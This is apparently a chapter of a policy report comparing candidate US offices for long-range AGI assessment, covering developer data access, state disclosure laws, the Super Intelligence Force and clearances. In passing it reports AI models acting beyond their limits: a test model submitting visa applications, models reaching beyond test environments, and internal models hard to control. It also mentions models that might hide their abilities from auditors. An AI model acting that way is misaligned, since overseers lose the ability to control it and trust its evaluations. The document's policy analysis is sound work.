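The laboratories' access to developer data is deep but narrow. If a company announced that it had AGI, NNSA might know how much its previous model could help a bomb-maker, and Los Alamos might have run one of its models on a classified network, as NNSA (2025) described for OpenAI's models on Venado. Neither arrangement would reveal the company's training plans or how much of its research was being done by AI. For now CAISSI has broader access, through its agreements with five developers. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department much more access than CAISSI has, but the same legal powers would help any office that Congress gave them to.

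No other candidate has as many scientists, and the laboratories can lend an office a chemist or a chip designer for a month. They also keep people for whole careers, which suits long-range work better than the short tours of duty that Kratsios wants for CAISSI. They are weaker in frontier AI, because companies pay far more and Los Alamos is far from San Francisco. Working conditions are another weakness, as NNSA told the GAO that many of its science and engineering facilities are decades old.

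The laboratories' strongest point is their ability to handle classified information. They can hold weapon designs, intelligence and a company's model weights in the same secure building, and their scientists also publish openly in journals. An office there could draw on experience with both classified work and open publication, though the stockpile assessment, its most obvious model, has no public version.

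The laboratories are weakest on policy reach. A finding about AI would normally go from a laboratory through the Energy Department to its Secretary, who controls few of the decisions the government would have to make because of AGI. The stockpile reports reach the President intact because Congress requires it by law. Congress could require the same for an annual AGI assessment, which would get the findings to the President but would not make other departments act on them.

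## The case for a new body

None of the four existing candidates has all the information and expertise an AGI assessment needs. The Pentagon has the war plans, the intelligence agencies have secrets from abroad, CAISSI has test results on American models, and the Energy Department has expertise in nuclear matters and the power grid. A new body could study American and foreign AI, civil and military, together. But it would start with no staff and no agreements with developers, and most published designs for new bodies are for other work, such as testing models or regulating companies. The best trial of the idea so far is the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that President Trump announced in October 2026. It has powerful members and a deadline, but no known long-range task.

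### What falls between the offices

Even when ONA was open, some of its admirers thought it covered too little. CNAS's *Mind the Gap* (2024) praised ONA's work on technology but objected that the office asked mainly how each trend would affect the US military. ONA's analysts also had to divide their time between technology and other subjects. CNAS cited semiconductors, 5G phone networks and biotechnology as examples of subjects on which the government had lacked long-term analysis.

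Military analysts had little reason to study who would build the next phone network, because a phone network is not a weapon. By the time the US government began pressing its allies to exclude the Chinese supplier Huawei from 5G, many of them already had Huawei equipment in their older networks and faced a large bill for replacing it.

Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood make a similar argument about electricity in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda. They argue that a small office could have predicted AI's energy shortage years ahead by tracking scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more computing power. If the electricity needed for the largest training runs doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold in five years, and a large power station can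 take longer than that to plan and build.

Both examples benefit from hindsight. In 2015 an office like this would also have had to decide how seriously to take driverless cars, which many experts expected to be common by 2020. A fair judgment of the office's value would have to count its false alarms as well.

The gaps probably matter more for AGI, because a single question can require knowledge from several departments. Suppose an American company seems likely to automate most of its AI research in 2028, and the President asks whether Beijing might respond by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The answer depends on the company's real progress, China's own chip supply, the Chinese navy's readiness, and how long American data centers could keep growing without new chips. A Pentagon analyst would probably start with the navy and a Commerce Department analyst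 with the chips, and neither would have all the facts.

A new body would also have no older mission to protect, such as buying weapons, spying with AI models or promoting American exports. Congress could give it a long-serving director like ONA's, let its analysts include their dissents in its reports as the intelligence agencies do, and forbid cabinet secretaries to change those reports. Congress could also apply most of these rules to an existing office, but a broad remit would be harder to add, because a Secretary of Energy has little reason to pay for studies of the Chinese navy.

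### The designs on offer

Two proposals come close to this description. CNAS called for an Office of Technology Net Assessment, though its short summary does not specify a head, staff or budget. Senators Michael Bennet, Todd Young and Mark Warner introduced the Global Technology Leadership Act in 2023. The bill, which did not become law, would have had the President set up an Office of Global Competition Analysis to compare the United States with other countries in important technologies, including AI. Hegseth closed ONA 13 months after CNAS published its proposal, so the gap CNAS complained about has probably grown.

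Both offices would have covered technology in general, so they might have repeated the problem that CNAS found at ONA, with a few analysts having to divide their time among AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. An AGI office would need a narrower subject.

Salvador and colleagues agree that the government needs more foresight, but instead of creating a new office, they would put "hubs of strategic AI foresight" in CAISSI (then still CAISI) and the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats. Congress would write both into law, increase their funding and give them ways to influence other agencies. This proposal seriously challenges the case for a new body because its supporters want much the same work done. But it would split the work between two departments. It would also have forecasters identify regulations for the government to remove before they slow the industry, and an office with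 that job might be slow to notice reasons for caution.

A September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go much further. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Such a department would need good forecasts, if only to know which systems were approaching the legal limit. But its analysts might find it awkward to report that the pause was letting China catch up. Like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Sanders-Casar bill will expire with this Congress in January unless it passes.

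Contractors could also do some of the work. The Federation of American Scientists suggested four FFRDCs that could check the NSA's model tests:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already know the agencies involved. The procedure would resemble FedRAMP, the government's approval system for cloud services, in which outside assessors check the services and federal officials decide whether to approve them.

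An FFRDC could do long-range work too. RAND, which ran the crisis game about AGI, operates several. But an FFRDC works for the agency that sponsors it, so the government would still have to decide which agency the office belongs under. A Pentagon-sponsored center would probably get the Pentagon's information and send most of its findings to Pentagon officials.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse for audits of AI models. The clearinghouse would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers, and companies could opt in to paying fees that fund the system. If developers chose their own auditors, an auditor hoping to be rehired would have a reason to be lenient. The proposal is for model evaluation rather than forecasting, but a clearinghouse that kept every major developer's audits for several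 years could be very useful to forecasters.

| Design | Location | Money and powers | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Net Assessment (CNAS) | A new office | Analysis; no budget specified | Long-range assessment of technology |
| Office of Global Competition Analysis (Senate bill) | Wherever the President put it | Analysis | Comparing countries' technology |
| Foresight hubs (Salvador and colleagues) | Commerce and State departments | More money and influence over other agencies | Foresight, alongside current work |
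| Department of Artificial Intelligence (Sanders and Casar) | A new department | Part of a bill to ban superintelligent AI | Control of AI development |
| FFRDC as outside assessor (Federation of American Scientists) | An existing contractor-run center | Government funding; no final say | Checking model tests |
| Evaluation clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | A new federal body | Opt-in industry fees; accredits and assigns auditors | Model evaluation |

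None of these designs is for an office that would study only AGI, over the long term, in both the United States and China. Such an office could be as small and cheap as ONA was.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Vice President, the defense and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (ABC News, 2026).

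The Super Intelligence Force has more powerful members than any other existing candidate, but its instructions combine assessment with promotion. Trump told the force to coordinate federal efforts to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to the announcement quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the force would assess risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). A long-range office should be free to conclude that leading matters less than expected, for example because China gains more by spreading AI through its factories. A group whose stated purpose is to keep the lead would find it hard to report that.

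The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. Gold reported that this started a 120-day window, which would end on February 12, 2027. By then the force is supposed to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Stan noted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) that members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting.

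Much of the force's early work has been about incidents. It first acted after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The leaders then warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Michael is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the voluntary accord that six developers signed in September.

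In early December the force and the six companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. Each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves, an arrangement the clearinghouse proposal is meant to avoid.

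It is unclear whether the charter gives the force its own staff or money. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out that Trump did not say what powers the force would have when he announced it. All its members have other jobs, as do those of the Pentagon's steering committee on AI. Its known tasks are coordinating departments, handling incidents and writing one report on risks and opportunities. That report could look years ahead, but long-range assessment also requires people who stay long enough to check whether earlier forecasts were right.

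Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, expects the force to do a little net assessment. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), he predicts that Clayton will let the six companies set up an organization to regulate themselves, and that the force would judge whether the safety rules were weakening the US position against China. Nguyen also wants a national laboratory or an FFRDC, such as Sandia or the Software Engineering Institute, to help decide which dangers the companies should measure. That would give the force some technical expertise, mainly for testing.

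### The science advisers' report

At its first meeting, the force agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The study will cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civil and military uses, and "model control and accountability".

The third area could include one of the most important AGI questions, whether people will be able to control systems more capable than themselves. But the list omits how fast AI is improving, whether AI will soon do most AI research, and what China would do about an American lead. The advisers could raise these subjects anyway. If they follow the list closely, they will produce a survey of dangers. An assessment office could use that survey but would still have to connect it to the rivalry with China.

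The council's members are also a concern. According to TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team*, Sacks and Michael Kratsios co-chair it, and its members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Huang and Su probably know more about the future supply of AI chips than anyone in government, which would help any forecast. But all three lead companies that could lose money if the report recommended slowing down. Zuckerberg, who runs an AI developer, would also be advising on how to hold developers accountable.

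### Objections and replies

Some developers expect AGI within a few years, and a new office might spend the first of those years hiring. Hiring would be hard, according to Salvador and colleagues. In 2025 most federal salaries were capped at $195,200, and those for the most senior posts at $250,600, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earned more than $500,000. Recruits from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies.

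But the office would not need many people. Salvador and colleagues suggest letting agency heads each hire up to 20 AI experts outside the usual hiring and pay rules, and 20 people would be more than ONA had. The government's Tech Force program, which brings technical staff into agencies for one or two years, drew 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month for about 1,000 places. Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, heads the personnel office that runs the program, so he is well placed to find a dozen analysts, though only for a couple of years.

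A new office could also borrow staff from other agencies. After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush created the Terrorist Threat Integration Center to combine foreign and domestic intelligence on terrorism. It opened in May 2003 with people from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies. An AGI office could similarly bring together a tester from CAISI, a China analyst from the CIA and a grid specialist from the Energy Department. Their home agencies would have to do without them, though, and CAISI in particular has few people to spare.

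A new body might also repeat work that others already do. The Pentagon's steering committee must give Congress its own report less than two weeks before the force's deadline. Developers already deal with CAISI's testers, the NSA and the force, and another office would mean more requests to the same busy engineers. The best reply is that the new body should leave testing to others and use their results to make the comparison that is currently nobody's job. Some duplication in forecasting would be useful, because if one office predicted AGI in 2029 and another in 2036, the president would know how uncertain the date was.

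Getting data is a harder problem. A new body would have no right to any company's information. CAISSI took 21 months to go from two developer agreements to five. The President could order CAISSI and the NSA to share what they have, but the companies provided it for security testing and might object to its use in forecasts. Michael's reporting system would help less than it seems to, because it is meant for reporting things that go wrong. A company might report that hackers had stolen a model without mentioning that the model had doubled the speed of the company's research.

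The force's future also depends on the President. Trump created it with an announcement, and he or his successor could end it as easily. Trump's term ends in January 2029, which is too soon for a long-range office to learn from most of its forecasts. Congress could protect the force by writing it into law, and Bush's center offers a precedent. That center became part of the National Counterterrorism Center, which Bush created by executive order in August 2004 and Congress wrote into law that December. But Congress acted after an attack that had killed nearly 3,000 people, and it might not move so quickly for a forecasting office.

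A law would not make the office completely safe, either. Congress stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. One of them, *Slaughter*, arose when Trump fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission. If presidents can remove the head of an agency that Congress meant to be independent, calling the new office "independent" would not protect its director. Congress would probably do better to protect the reports, with a rule like the one for the nuclear laboratories.

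### How a new body does on the four tests

A new body would begin with the worst access to developer data of any candidate. If a company announced that it had AGI, the staff would at first have no earlier results to compare with the claim. The Super Intelligence Force is better placed than a typical new office, because the leading developers already meet its members and will be expected to report incidents to it, but meetings and incident reports don't replace years of following a company's progress. New legal powers could improve a new body's access, as they could for the laboratories.

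A new body would also start without technical staff, but its director could hire AI researchers and China specialists together instead of adding them to a team built for other work. The force's leaders include lawyers, investors and officials, and it would probably depend on other agencies or an FFRDC for technical judgments.

A new office would have difficulty handling secrets because it would need secure rooms, cleared staff and permission to see intelligence. Placing it inside an FFRDC or the DNI's office would solve much of this. The advantage of a new body is that Congress could require a public version of every major assessment before the body developed habits of secrecy. The force has not yet shown how open it will be, and its February report will be the first real evidence.

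Policy reach could be the new body's greatest strength. The force's members could take a finding to the President and to the secretaries responsible for defense and finance in the same week, and its coordinating role covers the whole government. An office under the force or elsewhere in the White House would have much of that reach while the President was interested. An FFRDC or a clearinghouse would have much less, because its findings would have to pass through the agency responsible for it.

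## Whether access to developers' data depends on the office or on the law

None of the five candidates can get everything a long-range assessor would need from AI developers. Some people think access depends on which office does the work, because companies share most with officials they trust. On that view, the government could lose much of what it now learns if the work moved from the Commerce Department to the NSA. Others think companies would disclose the most sensitive facts only under a legal duty, and that they would then disclose them to any office Congress named, so Congress could choose the office on other grounds. The legal view looks stronger for training plans, computing use and research automation, which no published voluntary agreement clearly covers. Trust probably matters more for how candid companies are about what they do share.

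### Trust or a duty?

CAISI is good evidence that an office can gain access through trust, because it persuaded five developers to let it test their models even though it could not require them to. The British institute also relies on consent and may be getting more access from the same American companies, so the office probably makes some difference. Developers also like voluntary schemes. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the June 2026 order that created the 30-day early-access window.

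Aviation offers a precedent. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began asking pilots to report their own safety mistakes. Many pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares anything, and aviation workers have since sent it well over a million reports. But the FAA also waives most penalties for people who promptly report an accidental violation, so the change of office may explain only part of the success.

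An AI developer may have more to lose from disclosure. If its AI had doubled the speed of its research, telling the government could lead to export controls, a leak to a rival or pressure to slow down, while saying nothing would do the company little harm. A friendly office can't do much to change that incentive, but a large fine for withholding the information could.

Some developers have themselves asked for legal duties. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June that Trump's order should go further and require tests for several dangers, including automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September he conceded that although Anthropic's safety documents run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

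OpenAI's own plan would have CAISSI measure recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the plan reads as a list of obligations, even though some depend on others. For example, CAISSI could not compare two companies' figures until everyone had agreed on what to measure.

These companies have a stake in the rules, because a leading company loses less under a duty that binds every developer than by disclosing its secrets alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules for its own benefit.

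### What an assessor would need to know

| Developer data | What the assessor would ask | What pre-release testing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Which models exist, what can they do, and since when? | The abilities of the model the company submits, but not of those it keeps |
| Training plans | How large is the next training run, and when does it start? | Almost nothing |
| Computing use | How many chips does the company have, and how many of them work on research? | Almost nothing |
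| Research automation | How much of the company's research does AI do, and how much faster is the research as a result? | Whether the model can do sample research tasks |
| Security incidents | Has anyone stolen a model, or has a model escaped its controls? | Weaknesses that could cause an incident, but not past incidents |

The limits of testing are clearest for research automation. A tester might find that a model can repeat in an hour a machine-learning experiment that would take a person a week. The tester would still not know whether the company runs ten copies of the model or 100,000, or whether a shortage of chips is holding back its research. Two companies with equally good models could therefore be improving them at very different speeds.

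Computing use is the easiest item to estimate from outside. Analysts can study satellite photographs of data centers, power contracts, and chip sales. But the photographs would not show whether a company had moved half its chips from serving customers to running experiments.

### Models that stay inside the company

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills about models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and about a debate over whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the companies.

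The sources were anonymous, and those who want the companies to stop training may have stressed the most alarming facts. But in the replies that Mills quoted, neither company denied the gap. OpenAI mentioned new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". There is also public evidence of what the unreleased models can do, since an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

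The 30-day window would not cover a model that a company kept for its own research. Testing just before release can also come too late. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

Unreleased models could also distort comparisons with China. CAISI's tests in the spring put DeepSeek about eight months behind publicly available American models. If the best model inside an American company were six months ahead of the best public one, the real lead would be about 14 months, unless Chinese companies were also holding models back. Mills's sources called the gap between internal and public models large but didn't give the figure in months that an assessor would need.

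### The federal rule that Trump revoked

The federal government has demanded some of this data before. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same threshold as in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training, how they protected the models, who held the weights, and how the models did in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made companies report quarterly on their plans for the next six months.

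Those plans would have been valuable to an assessor. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The public knows this because Anthropic chose to announce it. Under the proposed rule, the Commerce Department would probably have already had the original date.

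Biden's order did not require companies to report how much of their research AI was doing, and it imposed no general duty to report incidents. It lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, before the department had finished the quarterly rule, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct.

The order rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to study the industries national defense depends on. Anyone who willfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is too small to matter to OpenAI, but its executives would take the risk of prison seriously.

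A president could use the Defense Production Act to require developers' reports again without a new law, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act. But critics argued that Biden had stretched the act by applying it to AI models, and no court settled the question before his order ended. A developer could sue over a new order. The next president could also revoke it, so an assessor might lose the data just as several years of reports were becoming useful.

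### What the states require

California's *SB 53* is the best-known disclosure law now in force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Each report must state whether the company was using the model internally, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The law therefore covers some unreleased models.

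*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. This approach combines elements from both sides of the argument about access.

The law's definitions leave out much of what an assessor would want to know. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If Chinese spies copied an American company's best model and quietly used it for research, the company might not have to report the theft to California, though few events would change the rivalry between the two countries more. A company could also automate most of its research without telling the state if it did not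 consider that a catastrophic risk. Ziosi and colleagues say California will need to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and will also need to respond to recursive self-improvement.

California's reports go to an agency known mainly for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. It has begun to gain some AI expertise, since Michael Chen, a contributor to *Trust but Verify*, now works there.

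When New York's law takes effect in January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to the state, which is setting up an AI office in its Department of Financial Services. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York also require developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. A federal office can easily get those documents, but the companies write them for the public and leave out their training plans.

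Massachusetts might go further by requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Its Senate passed this requirement, according to Mendelsohn (2026) in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, but the House version of the bill does not include it. The bill will die if the two chambers do not agree by January 5.

### The White House accord

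The accord that Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on September 29, 2026 does not compel its signatories to do anything. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and send the results to an independent committee of its own board.

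An assessor would want to read those reports, particularly because they should cover models still in training. But they go to the company's directors, not to the government. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

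In December the companies accepted dates for hiring auditors, forming safety teams and taking several other steps. Each is to announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31, Stan reports. By January 31 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. An assessor could compare the timetables to see which company expects to fall behind. None of the dated commitments involves giving the government an auditor's findings.

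The quality of the audits is also uncertain. In *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who can do the work. The question is still fair, because an auditor with little experience of frontier AI could check that a company had followed its own procedures and miss a model that was hiding its abilities.

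### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer's proposal would give an assessor the most information. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and controls on the overall pace of AI.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a company and have access like an employee's. Unlike a tester who sees only what a finished model can do, they might also read the plan for the next training run or notice that researchers had stopped writing their own code. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

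The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has set itself a wait of 14 days, while Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh. To enforce either wait, someone would have to record when each model was ready and when it started work on its successor. Those records would give an assessor some of the best evidence available on research automation.

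Anthropic's policy framework from June would require developers to tell a federal agency about serious security incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder. Developers would also have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, under a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies.

In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants a federal law to mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Without that freedom, a weak federal law could override California's and leave an assessor with less information than before.

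None of this is law yet, and while the arrangement is voluntary, a company can presumably end it when an evaluator's questions become unwelcome. Embedded evaluators could also grow too sympathetic to the people they work beside every day.

### Passing secrets from one agency to another

An AGI office would often need data that a company had given to someone else.

| Route | Who gets the information | Could a federal AGI office see it? |
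|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | CAISSI, the NSA and other agencies in the review | Only as far as the companies' terms allow |
| A revived version of Biden's rule | Commerce Department | Probably, if it kept the information confidential |
| California's law | Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports, yes; the law gives no clear permission for internal-use summaries |
| New York's law | The state's new AI office | Probably incident reports, since lawmakers modeled much of the final law on California's |
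| White House accord | The company's board committee | Only if the company agrees |
| Amodei's proposal | Embedded evaluators | It would depend on what Congress wrote |

Under the Trade Secrets Act, federal officials who disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. The Act doesn't specify whether giving a secret to another agency counts as disclosure, so a cautious official would want written permission. Another law lets agencies share information they have collected when no other rule forbids it, and officials who receive it face the same penalties for leaking it.

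Voluntary agreements can be stricter than either law. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev 2026) reports that the government's testing framework includes confidentiality terms. Because the White House has not published the framework, outsiders can't check whether it would let the NSA share a company's test results with forecasters outside the agency.

Biden's rule would probably have caused fewer problems. The Defense Production Act protects information that companies submit in confidence, but the Commerce Department has long used the act to survey defense suppliers for the Pentagon and other agencies.

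California's law lets state officials send incident reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security. But it doesn't give similar permission for the internal-use summaries, which are probably the state documents an AGI office would most want to read. The emergency office must limit those summaries to staff who need to know.

Congress has solved a similar problem for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The committee must not disclose what it learns to the public, but since 2018 its chair has been able to share that information with other government bodies, under confidentiality rules, when national security requires it.

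A law for AGI assessment could grant the same permission but limit its use. Assessors could receive companies' secrets but not pass them to officials who set export controls or negotiate contracts. That might persuade developers to be more candid, as NASA did with pilots by removing names. The limit would need an exception for emergencies, since an assessor who learned that a company was losing control of a model would have to warn someone.

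### What would settle the dispute

A congressional committee could get the most direct evidence of whether voluntary sharing works by asking Anthropic and OpenAI, in confidence, when each of their strongest internal models finished training. It would then ask CAISI and the NSA when they first tested or heard about each one. If the agencies usually knew within a few weeks, voluntary sharing would be working much better than its critics think. Delays of six months or more would be strong evidence for requiring disclosure by law.

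The reported move of three CAISSI officials to the White House could show how much access to developers' data depends on the office, because the officials and their legal powers would stay the same while their office changed. If developers then became less willing to submit models with the safeguards off, that would support the view that access depends on trust in a particular office. A new director or a public quarrel with a company could also affect developers' willingness, so the committee would need to look at all five developers.

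California will soon provide some evidence about whether legal duties produce information that voluntary sharing doesn't. Its emergency office must report to the legislature on critical safety incidents every year from January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If a report included incidents that federal officials had never heard about, that would be evidence that they do.

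A low count would be harder to interpret. Mascellino reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed cases in 2026 in which models reached beyond their test environments. Many of those cases may fall outside California's narrow definition. The state will also publish only anonymous totals, so its own officials would have to do the matching.

The best comparison would be between a company's confidential summary for California and what it told CAISI about the same model. An important fact that appeared only in the summary would suggest that the company disclosed it because the law required it to. But someone would have to see both, and California's law does not clearly allow the state to share the summary.

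## Whether secrecy and technical talent can be had in one place

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model that trails American ones by eight months. An outside researcher reads the company's technical paper and sees that its engineers have found a much cheaper way to train models. An American intelligence officer knows from an intercepted message that the company has smuggled in 50,000 advanced chips. Together, these facts suggest the gap could close quickly. But the researcher has no clearance, and the officer doesn't understand why the training method matters.

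Supporters of a cleared office argue that only cleared staff could connect the two facts. Supporters of an open office reply that clearances, secure rooms and limits on publishing keep out the people who understand frontier AI, and that outsiders can't correct work they can't read. Both arguments are sound, but the conflict is probably less serious for a small assessment office than for a large testing center. An office of 20 might need only four or five people with both a top-level clearance and experience training frontier models.

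### What recruits give up

CAISSI, then called CAISI, advertised for an AI research scientist in December 2025 at $120,579 to $195,200 a year, according to NIST's *Open CAISI Position for an AI Research Scientist*. The top of that range is the cap on most federal salaries. New PhDs who join AI companies often get twice the cap (about $390,000), and senior researchers get at least five times the cap (nearly $1 million), according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*.

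The federation also points out that many top industry researchers have looked for university jobs at far lower salaries for more freedom in their research. An office that let its staff publish could therefore attract some people it could not otherwise afford. A secret office would lose much of that advantage. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence usually have to submit related writing for government review for the rest of their lives, which could discourage anyone who hopes to return to a university.

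Cleared staff may also have worse tools. NSPM-11 directed the national security agencies to buy AI models faster, to close the gap between what the public can use and what their own staff can. An analyst who works mainly with older models could easily misjudge what the newest ones can do.

### Clearances and citizenship

A defense contractor's employee who applies for a Top Secret clearance waits 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers. The paperwork takes 20 days and the investigation takes 97. Officials then take another 126 days to decide, and hiring more investigators would not shorten that stage.

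The government's own figure for vetting time, in the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, is 205 days across all agencies, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. AI researchers with foreign business ties might often be in that tenth. Investigations for the most sensitive jobs have dropped from 157 days to 60, again excluding the slowest tenth, according to the council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)*. About 80% of people being vetted can start work on a preliminary decision.

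While waiting for a clearance, a new analyst could do unclassified work, such as studying published Chinese models. Interim clearances save months, but agencies grant them unevenly, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. Political appointees have sometimes received clearances within days. An eight-month wait would be disastrous in an emergency, but a long-range office could plan for it, as long as its recruits didn't take other jobs in the meantime.

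Citizenship is harder to work around. Only US citizens can get the clearances this work often requires, and a significant share of the AI experts in the United States are not citizens, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025). Naturalized citizens can apply, but researchers on work visas cannot. The institute adds that the rules on past drug use may discourage applicants from Silicon Valley. Even CAISI, the government's more open AI office, required citizenship in its advertisement for a job that included writing papers for publication. That requirement excludes many of the people that supporters of openness want to hire.

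### Faster ways to hire

The institute identified three promising routes for bringing in outside experts quickly.

| Route | Main advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The expert's home institution can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies, including AI developers |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to people from companies | They may not do work that regular employees already do |
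| Schedule A | Simpler hiring and a wider choice of duties | The home employer can't share the cost |

An AGI office might use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in a professor and Schedule A to hire an engineer from OpenAI. But even these routes routinely take three to six months, and a security clearance can take longer.

### How Britain did it

The British AI Security Institute is the best evidence that one organization can have both secrecy and talent. One interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, and the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led a team at OpenAI (AI Security Institute). The institute has about 200 staff, according to its 2026 advertisement for a director, and more than 100 of them are technical. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's annual $10 million.

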